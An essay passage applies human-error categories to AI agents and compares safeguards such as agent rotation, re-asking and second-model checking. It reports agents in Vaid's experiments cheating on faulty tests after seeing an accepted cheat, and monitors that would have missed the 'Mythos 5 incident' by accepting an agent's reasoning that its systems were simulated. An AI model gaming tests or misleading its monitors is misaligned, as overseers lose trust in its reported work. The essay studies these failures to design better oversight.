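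Safeguards based on a typical human weakness need more thought. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do one task too long. A model does not tire, but replacing an agent can make repeated cheating less likely. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

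Warnings from colleagues also work, but they need to come early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled as accepted.

#### Asking again

Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers, a safeguard that would exhaust the patience of a human respondent. This can correct errors that occur on only some attempts. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models in *Humanity's First Exam*, was right 75 per cent of the time on one attempt and had an 85 per cent chance of being right at least once in four attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 97.8 and 97.9 per cent. Its few errors nearly always recurred, so repeating the question word for word would hardly help.

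Rewording a question may be a better way to correct errors. When one of the top 12 models failed anything in a family of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them. But the variants could have different answers, so this does not directly test whether rewording a single question corrects an error.

#### Asking another model

A second checker is most useful when the two checkers miss different errors. Suppose the first misses 10 per cent of errors. If the second independently misses 10 per cent, 1 per cent get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of the errors that the first missed, 6 per cent get past both.

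The evidence on whether models share errors is mixed. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions whose answers both models knew. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both got wrong between 10 and 36 per cent. That overlap is low, but two models that each failed 10 per cent of the questions, and whose errors were unrelated, would overlap by only about 5 per cent. Kelly and colleagues found stronger signs of shared errors. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61 per cent of the failures on average, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance.

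The studies differ in ways that could explain this. One used small models from 2024 and text trivia. The other used 2026 models and many questions with images, all chosen because some earlier model had failed them. Until someone tests the two models being paired, a designer should not assume that the second is an independent check, especially on images. A person may be the better second reader for images, since people did best where the models did worst. To limit automation bias, the person should answer before seeing the model's answer.

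A checking model can also repeat an error made by the agent it checks. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the agent's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A second nurse who hears the first nurse's explanation before looking at the chart could be misled in a similar way. The checker should see the evidence first, and it may be better if it never sees the explanation.

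Schneier and Sanders also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, so that existing safeguards would catch them. This could make errors easier for people to recognise. But if the model then failed where people do, a person would be less useful for checking its work.

### Using the categories without describing a mind

Analysts can use the human terms despite these mismatches. The errors that Simhi and colleagues separated respond to different remedies, whether or not a small language model "knows" anything in the human sense. Analysts do need definitions they can test, and the table gives one possible set of definitions.

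| Human category | Test for a model | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | It fails only some repeats of the same task, or its answer contradicts its own correct working | Repeat the task and compare, or check the answer with ordinary software |
| Knowledge-based mistake | It never gives the right answer, however the question is worded | Supply a source to consult |
| Perceptual error | It answers correctly once someone describes the image in words | Add a human reader or another sensor |
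| Violation | It continues after someone restates the rule and corrects its information | Block the action, then change the training |

The tests can overlap. A model that misreads an image on some attempts but not others meets the tests for both a slip and a perceptual error. An analyst can record both and try the easier remedy first. Nobody has yet checked whether different coders would agree when they use these definitions.

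Describing machine errors in human terms becomes risky when it leads analysts to conclusions that the tests do not support. "The agent believed it was in a simulation" can end an inquiry too soon because it sounds like an explanation, as nearly happened at Anthropic. Another investigator could check a report of behavior, such as "the agent continued after we gave it clearer evidence."

Words such as "cheating" and "violation" can also suggest that the agent alone was at fault. In Vaid's experiments, the agents broke a written rule, but the task also included a test that no correct program could pass. For many agents, it also included a sentence saying that passing code would be accepted. An investigator who recorded only the agents' violations would leave both the test and the sentence unchanged.
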